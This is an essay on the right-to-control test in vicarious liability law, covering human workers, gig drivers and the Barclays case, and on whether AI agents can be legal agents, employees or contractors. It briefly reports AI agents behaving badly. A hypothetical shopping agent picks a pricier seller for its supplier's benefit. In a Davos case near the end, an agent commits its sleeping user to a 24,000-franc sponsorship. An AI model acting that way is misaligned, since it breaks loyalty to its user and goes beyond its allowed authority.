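# The right-to-control test for employees and independent contractors, and liability for AI agents

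## The right-to-control test for human workers

The right-to-control test is the traditional common-law rule for telling an employee from an independent contractor. This distinction often decides who pays when a worker injures somebody. For example, a shop owner may employ a clerk and hire an electrician to repair the lighting. If the clerk carelessly pulls a box down on a customer, the customer can claim damages from both the clerk and the shop. If the electrician carelessly drops a light fitting on the customer, the customer can usually claim only from the electrician. The shop itself did nothing wrong in either case. H2O's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of an open law casebook, uses the same two workers and distinguishes them by who controls the work. The owner sets the clerk's hours and pay and gives the clerk instructions, while the electrician sets the hours and fee for the repair,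 brings the tools and decides how to do the job.

A careless injury like this is a tort, a civil wrong, such as negligence or defamation, for which the injured person can claim damages. Vicarious liability is liability for another person's tort that arises from one's relationship to that person rather than from any fault of one's own. Its most common form is respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes an employer liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of employment, roughly the conduct that belongs to the job. The clerk remains liable along with the shop.

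Respondeat superior is now part of agency law, the law of people who act for others. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act on behalf of another person or a company, called the principal, and subject to the principal's control. Lawyers just write "agent", but that word now also refers to AI agents, which are software that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as email, payments or machines. The right-to-control test developed entirely around human beings, and a computer program does not count as a legal agent under current American doctrine. Legal scholars have still tried to apply the test to AI agents, and they have reached opposite answers.

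Respondeat superior entered English common law in the seventeenth century and had reached the United States by the nineteenth, according to Reyes (2023), in *A Third Category for Rideshare Drivers*. It came out of the law of masters and servants, in which a servant was typically someone who did manual or other unskilled work. Under the right-to-control test, courts classified a worker as an employee if the employer had a right to control both the manner and the result of the work, and as an independent contractor if the employer had a right to control only the result. Legislatures later used the same two terms in statutes on wages, discrimination and collective bargaining. Reyes warns that "employee" now serves two unrelated purposes, since wage statutes use it to determine what a worker can demand from the firm and tort law uses it to determine what an injured stranger can demand. Courts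 nevertheless cite statutory cases as authority in tort cases, and vice versa.

### The test in the two Restatements

American courts often take their wording from the Restatements of Agency, which are summaries of the common-law rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. A Restatement is not itself law. Courts still use both the Second Restatement (1958) and the Third (2006).

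Section 220(1) of the Second Restatement defines a servant (the older word for an employee) as someone who performs services in another's affairs and whose "physical conduct" in doing so is subject to the other's control or right to control. Section 220(2) lists ten factors for courts to weigh, and courts may also consider others. In plain words, the ten factors usually point as follows.

| Factor | Suggests an employee | Suggests a contractor |
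|---|---|---|
| (a) Control under the agreement | The hirer may direct the details | The hirer may specify only the result |
| (b) Separate trade | The worker has no distinct occupation or business | The worker has one |
| (c) Local custom | People in this line of work usually have a supervisor | Specialists usually do it unsupervised |
| (d) Skill | The work needs little | The work needs a lot |
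| (e) Tools and workplace | The hirer supplies them | The worker supplies them |
| (f) Duration | The engagement is long or open-ended | The engagement is short |
| (g) Pay | The hirer pays by the hour, week or month | The hirer pays by the job |
| (h) Regular business | The work is part of what the hirer ordinarily does | The work lies outside it |
| (i) Belief | The parties think they are creating employment | They think they are not |
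| (j) Hirer's status | The hirer is in business | The hirer is not, like a householder |

No factor has a fixed weight, and the factors in a single case may conflict. Even for the electrician, some factors favor employee status, because the shop is a business and supplies the place of work. An airline pilot has far more skill than most contractors, but is clearly an employee, because the pilot flies the airline's planes on its schedule for a salary.

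Under section 7.07(3)(a) of the Third Restatement (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006), a legal agent is an employee if the principal controls the "manner and means" of the work or has the right to control them. Westbrook (2024), in *From Fidelity to Precarity*, a history of agency law, calls this rule terse compared with the ten factors of 1958. The drafters put a similar list of factors in their official comments but dropped "physical conduct" from the definition. The newer phrase better fits workers such as copywriters and telephone salespeople, whose physical movements matter little.

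Under both versions, the right to control counts whether or not the hirer uses it. An owner who has left a trusted clerk alone for ten years is still the clerk's employer, because the owner could order the clerk to restack the shelves tomorrow. If only actual orders counted, a business could avoid liability by supervising people less, and tort law should not encourage that.

Such a right is easy to confuse with ordinary commercial pressure, since every paying customer has some power over a supplier. *The Economic Basis of the Independent Contractor/Employee Distinction*, an essay on employment law, illustrates the difference with a grocer. A customer can threaten to shop elsewhere, but the grocer will ignore a customer's order to sweep the floor, while the grocer's stock clerk will obey the same order from the grocer. The essay also gives the example of a rider and a driver whose hundred-page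 contract doesn't say whether the driver may chat on the phone. The rider can tell the driver to stop chatting if the rider owns the car, but can only offer more money for silence if the driver owns it. Economists call this power over whatever the contract leaves open "residual control". The essay is about labor markets, not injured strangers, but its reasoning helps explain factor (e), because whoever owns the tools tends to decide how they are used.

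### Employees, other legal agents, and contractors who are neither

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) used one label, "independent contractor", for every worker who was not an employee. Under section 2(3), an independent contractor "may or may not be an agent". The Third Restatement found the term "equivocal in meaning and confusing in usage", as Westbrook reports, and replaced it with three classes of worker.

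Employees, such as shop clerks, are legal agents whose principal has a right to control the manner and means of their work. Some legal agents, such as brokers and attorneys, are not employees. A client tells an attorney what to aim for but does not direct how the attorney argues. The attorney still owes the client loyalty and can commit the client to a settlement. Other contractors are not legal agents and are hired just to deliver something. In *Lee Moor Contracting Co. v. Blanton* (1937), the Arizona Supreme Court gave the example of a builder paid to put up a house. The builder owes the owner a house that meets the contract, but has no general duty of loyalty and no power to sign anything in the owner's name.

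If the attorney or the builder runs somebody over on the way to work, the person who hired them is not liable, so the distinction between the two workers doesn't matter for such accidents. It does matter for other torts. An attorney or broker speaks for the principal, and outsiders may rely on what they say, so the principal can be liable for a lie they tell in a negotiation. Calling both kinds of worker "independent contractors" obscured this difference.

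The new vocabulary never fully caught on, and "independent contractor" is still widely used. Courts also do not distinguish the classes very consistently. For example, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) has a model jury instruction in *Agent and Principal* that defines every legal agent by the hirer's control over "manner and means", while the Third Restatement uses that control to define only employees.

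### Reasons for the line

It is not obvious that the shop should pay even for harm caused by its clerk. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that vicarious liability offended the "instinct of justice". *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control* (Potts, 2012), a note on an Arizona decision, gives the usual justifications. One is deterrence, since an employer who has to pay has a reason to choose careful people and organize the work so that fewer accidents happen. The drafters of the Third Restatement thought this might prevent more torts than suing the worker alone. Another is compensation, since workers often cannot pay a judgment, while a business usually can, and it can spread the cost through insurance and prices. A third is fairness, the idea that whoever profits from other people's work should bear the losses that come with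 it.

Of these, only deterrence distinguishes the clerk from the electrician without a further assumption. The owner can tell the clerk how to stack boxes but cannot tell the electrician how to hang a light fitting, and probably does not know how. Potts accordingly thinks it would be unjust to hold a hirer liable for conduct that the hirer could not have deterred. The arguments from profit and from spreading losses apply to the electrician's work too, since the shop benefits from having lights and could insure against accidents during the repair. They justify treating the two workers differently only if the contractor is a separate business that prices its own risks, buys its own insurance and can pay the customer itself. That assumption is reasonable for an established electrical firm but not for a firm that owns one van and nothing else, in which case the injured customer bears the loss.

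### When a hirer pays for a contractor's tort

Under the general rule in the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Independent Contractor*, someone who engages an independent contractor is not liable to others for the contractor's acts or omissions. The rule has several exceptions.

A hirer may be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising a contractor. Section 7.05 of the Third Restatement covers negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising a legal agent, and H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver while knowing that the driver likes to drive blindfolded. Section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts contains a similar rule for contractors generally. This liability is for the hirer's own fault, which the injured person must prove. That is often hard, because the hirer may have had no warning that the contractor was unsafe.

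The law makes some duties nondelegable. A hirer may pay a contractor to perform such a duty, but the hirer is still liable if the contractor performs it badly. In some states, a shop has a nondelegable duty to keep its premises safe for customers, so a customer hit by a light fitting that a contractor installed badly may have a claim against the shop.

Unusually dangerous work is another exception. A company that hires a contractor to blast rock next to a row of houses is liable if the contractor's negligence causes the blast to damage the houses, because the danger is inherent in the work the company ordered. Sections 416 and 427 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts state versions of this rule. The rule does not cover carelessness unrelated to the special danger, such as the blasting crew's driver running a red light on the way to lunch.

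The last doctrine is apparent authority. A person has it when outsiders reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that the person may act for the principal. Under section 7.08 of the Third Restatement, a principal is liable when a legal agent uses apparent authority to commit a tort or to conceal one. In the casebook example, a seller tells customers that a helper will handle the sale of a bicycle. If the helper lies about what the bicycle is made of, the seller is liable for the fraud, whether or not the helper is an employee, because the rule depends on what the customer had reason to believe. The rule is useful mainly for torts committed through dealings and statements, such as fraud and defamation, and does little to help a pedestrian hit by a van.

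Apparent agency, a related doctrine, also covers physical injuries. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, the injured person must show that the hirer's words or conduct created the belief that the worker was its legal agent, and that the person reasonably relied on that belief and was harmed as a result. Hospital patients have often used the doctrine after mistaking an outside doctor for a member of staff. Its basis in precedent is disputed. According to *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart*, none of the precedents cited for section 429 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential statement of the rule, supports it.

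### Amazon's delivery drivers

Amazon's delivery drivers are harder to classify than the clerk or the electrician, for whom nearly all the facts support the same answer. After carriers such as UPS failed to deliver many Christmas orders on time in 2013, Amazon built a network of small logistics companies, called Delivery Service Partners, that hire the drivers. *When Amazon Drivers Kill* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2024) puts the network at about 2,500 companies and 260,000 drivers. When a van hits someone, Amazon argues that the logistics company is an independent contractor and that the driver works only for that company.

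This is plausible on paper, since the partner hires the drivers and Amazon tells the partner's owner to expect to manage daily operations. But through its orders to the partners, Amazon also dictates the drivers' wages, vans, scanners and vests. It requires 999 of every 1,000 deliveries to be on time, ranks the partners, and gives the best performers the more profitable routes. An average route has 250 packages, which leaves about two minutes for each. Many partners have no other customer, so losing the contract can bankrupt them. Under the ten factors, the drivers' work is plainly part of Amazon's regular business, requires no rare skill and uses equipment that Amazon specifies. The partner's place in the contracts and what the parties say they believe weigh against treating the drivers as Amazon's employees.

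In 2018, a Los Angeles court refused to dismiss an injured person's claim against Amazon in *Young v. NEA Deliver*, but in 2019 a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed one in *Hoffee v. AAC Transportation*. The Los Angeles court let the claim proceed without finding that Amazon was the employer. Cunningham-Parmeter sees the conflicting rulings as a sign of a deeper problem, which is that judges ask whether control exists but forget to ask why it matters. Cunningham-Parmeter proposes reading the test in light of its purposes, namely compensation, deterrence and what the article calls "fair loss-attribution", the idea that a firm should pay for predictable harms that its business helps to produce. Courts took a similar approach, though not uniformly, when taxi companies, pizza chains and telemarketers said that their workers were contractors.

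The deterrence argument is the best of these because it is the most closely tied to control. Amazon supplies the driving directions and could remove dangerous left turns from them, as UPS has done for its own drivers. A partner with a handful of vans has no say in how the routing software works. The facts also support the compensation argument. One crash killed a nine-month-old girl, and the firm operating the truck, which owned two delivery vehicles, went out of business afterwards. By itself, though, the need for compensation would justify suing any rich company with some connection to an accident. The argument from fair loss-attribution is hard to square with vicarious liability, which is supposed to apply without fault. Cunningham-Parmeter grants that the doctrine is formally no-fault but argues that an employer's blame often plays an unstated part in the outcome.

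In *What's the Gig?*, Russell (2026) is less hopeful about rescuing the test. The comment deals mainly with platforms such as Uber, which engage drivers without a logistics company in between. In *Bongiovi v. Pulla* (2024), a New York trial court found that Uber had "only incidental control" over a driver who had been in a crash, and ruled for the company before trial. Uber had relied on its own agreement, under which it has "no right to, direct or control" the driver. Nine years earlier, in a wage case, a federal court in California had found that Uber kept a "tremendous amount of control" over its drivers. The cases arose under different laws and different facts, so they do not strictly conflict. But *Bongiovi* exposes a weakness in a test based on rights, because the hirer usually drafts the document that sets out its rights. Courts can look beyond the wording, since factor (a) is only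 one of ten, but they do not always do so.

For gig work, Russell would drop the question of employee status and ask whether the worker committed the tort within "the scope of the gig". The platform would be liable if the conduct was of the kind the gig called for, fell roughly within its time and place, and served at least partly to complete it. A driver speeding to the next stop with a van full of Amazon packages would easily meet all three conditions. But the electrician would too, because he is also trying to finish a job. The proposal therefore depends on a clear boundary around gig work, and drawing one may bring back much of the argument about who is really in business for themselves.

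One practical objection to either kind of reform is that many states already require ride-hailing companies or their drivers to carry insurance, so victims may collect without proving control. Russell replies that policies have exclusions, that a catastrophic injury can exceed their limits, and that platforms whose own assets are safe have an incentive to lobby for lower coverage requirements, as Uber has done.

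### England: "akin to employment"

English courts apply a broader test, which requires employment or a relationship akin to it, and then a close enough connection between that relationship and the wrong. The UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020) was decided on the first requirement. From 1968 to about 1984, Barclays sent job applicants for medical examinations to Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor, who saw them alone in a consulting room at his home. After Bates died, 126 people sued the bank, alleging that he had sexually assaulted them. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held the bank vicariously liable for any assaults the claimants could prove.

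The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Lady Hale held that the question was, as always, whether the wrongdoer was carrying on business on his own account or was in a relationship akin to employment with the defendant. Barclays chose the questions on its report form and arranged the appointments, but companies make similar arrangements with window cleaners and auditors, who are independent contractors. Bates received a fee for each report and no retainer, could turn work down, had other patients and clients, and no doubt carried liability insurance. An American court applying section 220 would probably reach the same result, because the doctor did skilled work, had a separate practice, used his own premises and was paid by the report.

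The two approaches differ on people who have neither an employment contract nor a business. In doubtful cases, English judges may weigh five considerations from a 2012 decision about a Catholic teaching order. Control is one of them. Others include whether the work was part of the defendant's activity and whether the defendant created the risk by assigning the work. On this basis, the Supreme Court has held the Ministry of Justice liable for a prisoner working in a prison kitchen and a county council liable for abuse by foster parents, although none of them were employees.

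## Whether software can be a legal agent at all

The workers in the cases so far, including the prisoner in the kitchen, were all people the victim could in principle have sued. The Third Restatement treats employees as one kind of legal agent, so if software cannot be a legal agent, it cannot be an employee either, however closely a business controls it. Software also fits poorly in the category of independent contractor, because it has no business of its own and cannot pay damages.

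Suppose the shop owner replaces the clerk with a stocking robot run by an AI agent, and the robot pulls a box down on a customer. The owner may well have more control over the robot than over any clerk, but that control matters only if the test can apply to a robot.

### Comment e and the words "at present"

Under the Third Restatement of Agency (2006), a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (section 1.04, comment e). The comment adds that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An instrumentality is a thing that a person uses to change his or her own legal position. Animals are also instrumentalities, and the drafters' notes cite a case in which a court treated dogs as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute.

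*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) describes an "apparent consensus" that AI agents cannot be legal agents at common law. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) is consistent with that view because the alleged legal agent was the company that sold the software. But Kolt also points out that the drafters' phrase "at present" suggests the rule might change if technology improves, and that their support for their position was thin. They cited one article, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and none of the earlier writers who disagreed with their position. One of those writers, John Fischer, argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer in the same way as a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

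Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, gives more weight to the phrase "at present". Sommer had in mind a machine that "simply responds to its internal programming and external parameters". Powell infers that comment e covers only automated programs, which work in structured settings and adapt badly to surprises, and that it leaves open the possibility that autonomous systems, which can cope with unplanned events, could be legal agents. Today's AI agents plainly belong in the autonomous group. But the wording only partly supports Powell, because "at present" qualifies the sentence that calls programs instrumentalities and not the one that says they cannot be legal agents.

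### Personhood

It is also unclear what kind of change the drafters were waiting for, because their definition of a person does not mention intelligence. Section 1.04 covers individuals, governmental entities, and organizations or other entities with the legal capacity to "possess rights and incur obligations". A shell company with no staff is a person because a statute gives it that capacity, while a dog is not a person even though it has purposes and fears. Under this definition, a program far more capable than any clerk would still not be a person until a legislature or court gave it rights and duties.

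Powell thinks they should, arguing that personhood ultimately rests on moral recognition of autonomy. As a fallback, Powell discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern to put an AI system in control of a limited liability company with no human members. The company would be the legal person, and the software would run it. Powell acknowledges that state legislatures could close this route by amending their company statutes.

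*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) says that under current law an AI system is property, it has no rights or duties, and nobody can sue it. The paper cites *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor under the Patent Act. That case is weak evidence about tort law, because the same rule excludes corporations, which can be liable in tort.

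Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports that lawmakers in a handful of American states have introduced bills to bar AI personhood, while President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but each acted through human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace, so an AI agent with legal personality and no such officeholder would be new.

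Making the robot a legal person would not necessarily help the injured customer either. The customer could sue the robot, but it would have no money unless a statute required it to hold some. Whether the shop also had to pay would then depend on the control test.

### Consent and loyalty

Under section 1.01 of the Third Restatement, agency is also a relationship that both sides must agree to. Desai and Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that software cannot enter into such a relationship. Someone builds the software, and someone, often a different person, runs it. An AI agent can print "I agree", but this does not bind it, because it lacks the capacity to take on obligations.

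In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) replies that agency law requires mutual assent only because human agents have interests of their own. This seems right as far as consent goes. A shop needs a clerk's agreement because it may not force people to work for it, and no comparable reason applies to a robot.

Huberman says the same about loyalty, the duty of a legal agent to put the principal's interests first, arguing that a machine that exists only to serve its deployer has no reason to be disloyal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example that complicates this argument. A user asks a shopping agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. A human buyer who did this would breach the duty of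 loyalty. The software has no interests of its own, but the company does, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

The usual sanctions would not work on the software. A disloyal human agent can lose pay, have to return profits or owe punitive damages, and wants to avoid all of these. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfill a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and cannot be deterred by liability. Developers train models with negative numerical scores, but Desai and Riedl warn against equating a low score with a penalty that a person fears.

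All this matters more to the user than to a stranger. A customer injured when a shop's robot drops a box does not care whether the robot would cheat the shop. The deterrence argument for respondeat superior mainly concerns the employer, so it does not depend on the worker's fear of being sued. A shop that has to pay for its robot's accidents has the same reason to prevent them as it has to prevent a human worker's.

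### The need for an underlying tort

The customer's more serious problem is that the robot has not committed a tort. Respondeat superior makes an employer liable only for a tort that its employee has committed. If a clerk stacks boxes carefully and an earthquake brings them down, the shop is not vicariously liable, because the clerk did nothing wrong. If the clerk is careless, the shop owes damages only because the clerk does, and can in principle recover them from the clerk. Negligence is the breach of a duty of care, and only a person can owe one. A robot that drops a box is therefore not negligent in law, and the shop is not vicariously liable for it.

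Huberman argues that if a machine's behavior cannot be traced to anyone's careless design, instructions or use, its accidents are legally similar to natural events, and the victim bears the loss. People could then escape liability for a task by having a machine perform it. For example, the owner of a self-driving car might not have to pay for a crash caused by a mistake that would make a human driver liable.

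In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) tries to avoid the problem by treating an AI system as a "judgment-proof" agent, meaning one that cannot pay damages. The law would hold the human principal liable, not the AI system. Lior stresses that this gives the system no rights or duties. It is an instrument, like the golem of Jewish legend, and the rabbi who controls the golem is responsible for the damage it does. Lior argues that comparisons with products, animals and slaves all have the same structure, in which someone in control is responsible for something that cannot be held responsible itself.

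The comparison overlooks a doctrinal difference between a robot and a penniless clerk. A clerk who injures a customer owes damages even if he can't pay them, and the shop becomes liable for that debt. A robot owes nothing, so there is no debt for its principal to become liable for. Lior's better argument is about incentives. Only the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do very little. That is a good reason for making the principal pay, but it applies whether or not the robot is called an agent.

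### Judging what the software did

A more direct solution is to judge the software by its conduct and ignore any mental states it may have. Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts already do this with people. A driver who takes less care than a reasonable person would is negligent, even if the driver was trying hard. Courts also treat people as having intended an injury if they acted knowing that it was substantially certain to follow.

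Ayres and Balkin would use both techniques for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human's liability would depend on knowledge or recklessness, courts would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program had acted reasonably. In American defamation law, for example, a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule protects people who might otherwise be afraid to criticize politicians. But a language model that invents a politician's criminal record knows nothing in the relevant sense, so the politician could never win under this rule. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply it to AI, because a program has no political liberty and is not afraid of lawsuits.

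A model's developer might respond to the threat of liability by making the model refuse to discuss politicians. Ayres and Balkin consider readers' interest in receiving information, but do not think it justifies requiring proof of a state of mind that programs lack.

Their proposal also mixes two standards that can give opposite answers. A court could ask whether the robot handled the box as a reasonable person would have, or whether the shop's owner acted reasonably in buying, setting up and supervising the robot. An owner might buy a well-tested model and follow every instruction, and the robot might still pull down a box while a customer is standing underneath. The robot's conduct would fail the first standard, because a careful clerk would have waited, but the owner's conduct would meet the second.

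Under respondeat superior, even a careful employer is liable for a clerk's carelessness. Liability for a robot has the same effect only if the test is the robot's conduct. Ayres and Balkin seem to want this result when they compare AI agents to employees and say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software. But for defamation, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and would ask whether the model's designers were negligent, as in a case about a badly designed product.

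Under the test Huberman chooses, a machine commits a tort when its outward behavior falls below the care expected of a reasonable person. The deployer is vicariously liable if the harm came from a risk characteristic of the deployment. Huberman calls such machines "pure legal agents", meaning that their acts can create liabilities for the deployer but they have no legal personality or liabilities of their own. Comment e does not allow for this category, and Huberman concedes that adopting it is controversial. Its merit is that it supplies the tort needed for vicarious liability without making the machine a defendant.

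Under a human standard, a shop could be liable for a machine's mistakes even if replacing the clerk had made the aisles safer. A stocking robot might have half as many accidents as the clerk did, but some of them might be blunders that no person would make, such as mistaking a customer's bag for a box, and the shop would have to pay for those. A shop with an unusually careful clerk also pays for the clerk's rare lapses but benefits by paying less often, so the result is less unfair than it sounds.

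### Agency law as a guide

Some scholars find agency law useful for AI agents without settling whether AI agents can commit torts. In a passage that Kolt quotes, Scherer (2018) notes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that agency law "fully contemplates that agents will possess intelligence" and that they may depart from their instructions. AI agents are hard to fit into negligence law because they are unpredictable, but employees are ordinarily unpredictable too. Scherer challenges the position in comment e, arguing that the absence of personhood is not a sufficient reason to discard rules that suit the problem so well.

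Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes fast, autonomous and opaque, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. This objection is stronger for contracts than for injuries, because an employer may be liable for an employee's tort even if it had forbidden the conduct, provided the employee was still doing the job, though badly.

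Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate an AI system's legal status from the question of whose conduct its actions count as. They argue that attributing the actions to a person or company achieves what supporters of AI personhood want without giving the system any legal status. They also propose that courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule.

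Desai and Riedl, by contrast, use agency law to identify harms to avoid but reject applying it directly to software. They fear that calling software a legal agent will lead to legal personhood for software and shield the companies behind it from liability. Their remedies are mostly technical. An AI agent told to buy blueberries for at most $4 a pint cannot complete the purchase unless the store's system accepts the order, so the interfaces between programs can enforce limits that a human agent might ignore. Developers could also train AI agents to be loyal to their users, which would address the shopping example. These precautions are sensible in online commerce, where both sides have systems that can block a transaction, but they do little for the customer in the aisle, who has no software interface with the robot.

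Kolt likewise uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and does not examine how it would apply to AI agents in court. The article's main example is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The user cannot list every forbidden method in advance, may not understand what the AI agent is doing, and does not know whether it will pass work on to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with the same problems of discretion, hidden information and delegation. But Kolt doubts that its usual solutions will work for AI agents, which may not respond to financial rewards and may act too fast for a person to monitor. Kolt wants new rules that divide liability among the people who design, operate and use AI agents.

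### What follows if software is only an instrument

A user can still be liable for software that is classed as an instrument, and for some purposes that classification makes liability simpler. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew its terms. A company's automated statements can similarly count as the company's own.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, which the airline then refused to give. Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the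 argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for its own failure to take reasonable care to ensure that the information was accurate.

Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. Employers are generally liable for careless statements their staff make to customers at work, so calling the chatbot a "servant" should have made the airline liable. Its best argument would have been that the chatbot was an independent contractor, but customers could still have argued that the airline had presented the chatbot as speaking for the company.

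Accidents are harder to pin on the shop, because if the robot is treated as the shop's instrument, the shop is responsible for its movements only if the shop was at fault. The customer would have to show that the owner chose an unsuitable robot, set it up badly, ignored warnings or let it work too close to people. This resembles a claim for negligently hiring or supervising a worker, and it fails if the owner had no reason to expect trouble.

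The customer can also sue the manufacturer for a defective product. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where the product departs from its intended design, from design defects. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care, while a design claim usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A learned behavior fits neither category neatly, because no engineer chose it and every copy of the robot may have it.

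Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that problems like this call for targeted refinements, not a new system. Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so victims would not have to argue about alternative designs. Courts have already developed ways of dealing with uncertainty over what caused a harm in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Herbosch's proposal helps most when the data had an identifiable flaw. It does less for a customer when the robot dropped the box despite good data, a sound design and a careful owner.

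Mukherjee and Chang would make human fault easier to prove by using the system's behavior as evidence. The goals it pursued would be evidence of what people intended, its predictions of what they could have foreseen, and its safety features of how much care they took. If the robot's logs showed that it had detected the customer and estimated a high risk of injury, but it had no rule telling it to stop, the customer would have a good case against whoever left the rule out. This approach doesn't require a tort by the robot, but it still requires some human to have been at fault.

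David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) proposed strict liability for driverless-car crashes that nobody can explain. Strict liability applies without proof that a human or robot was careless, so courts would not have to decide whether the robot was a legal agent. It can also cover more accidents than respondeat superior, because an employer is not liable for accidents that happen despite an employee's reasonable care. Vicarious liability for robots would keep that limit, but only if courts were willing to ask whether a robot had been careless.

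## Employee or contractor: the test applied to AI agents

If courts treated an AI agent as a worker and called its conduct careless when a careful person would have acted differently, they would have to decide whether it is more like an employee, such as the shop's clerk, or a contractor, such as the shop's electrician. Lior and the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis compare it to the clerk, so the business that uses it would pay for its mistakes. Yiheng Yao of Stanford compares many AI agents to the electrician, so the user usually wouldn't pay.

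Courts have given little guidance. When the American Law Institute announced a project on AI liability in 2024, Mark Geistfeld, one of the scholars leading it, said there was not yet enough case law to restate. The project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, will therefore propose principles for courts and legislatures. It covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation.

### Arguments for employee status

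Lior argues that an AI agent meets the "vast majority" of the Second Restatement's criteria for a servant. The principal has great control over the agent's assignments, and the agent works under the principal's direction, has skills designed for those assignments, and serves for as long as it is switched on.

The article quotes only five of the ten factors: control, local custom, skill, duration and belief. Some of the missing factors would have helped Lior's argument, since a stocking robot does part of the shop's regular business and the shop is itself a business. Others are hard to apply to a robot, which has no wages and no trade of its own. Belief, which the article does quote, is also hard to apply, and Lior does not explain how software could believe that it is an employee.

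Lior also counts skill in favor of servant status, although under the Restatement a high level of skill usually suggests a contractor. On this factor, an AI agent that does something its user could not do, such as negotiating in Japanese, is closer to a contractor such as an electrician.

Lior's comparison with a servant also assumes that AI systems have a single purpose and no life outside their work, which was more reasonable in 2020. The AI agents Kolt describes take on open-ended goals such as market research, make their own plans and choose among tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. Lior distinguishes servants from other legal agents by the master's direct supervision, and these AI agents need much less of it. Lior accepts that the agency comparison may eventually fit only some kinds of AI.

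Lior's real argument for the employee label is that AI agents are "inherently insolvent", so if the principal does not pay, the victim may get nothing. This is a strong reason to choose the label, but it would be equally strong if the AI agent met none of the ten factors. Lior concedes that there is "something inherently false" about calling AI systems servants, and says that the point of the comparison is to make their principals strictly liable.

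In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) replaces the list with two conditions. A company employs an algorithm if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's civil and criminal harms as if a human employee had caused them. Diamantis worries that some companies are already automating work to reduce their liability.

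This definition avoids meaningless questions about a program's wages or beliefs. But the benefit condition does not help separate employees from contractors, since the shop benefits from both the clerk's work and the electrician's. Its main effect is to exclude companies that control an algorithm but gain little from it, such as a nonprofit that maintains a free model. Separating employees from contractors still depends on control, and the word "exercises" leaves it unclear whether an unused power to intervene would be enough.

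*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for judging models of vicarious liability for AI, including good outcomes, a realistic prospect of adoption, and support for programming values such as explainability. It finds that most available models fail these criteria. The right-to-control test would have a realistic prospect of adoption because judges already use it, but it would discourage explainability if a company could reduce its liability by choosing an AI agent that it could neither understand nor redirect.

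### The argument for contractor status

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, asks who planned the step that caused the harm. If a user sets only the goal and the AI agent works out how to reach it, Yao compares the user to the client of an independent contractor. Liability for a harmful step should then go to the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the AI agent could do, rather than automatically to the user. Yao treats AI agents that abandon the user's goal as a separate case.

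The main example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

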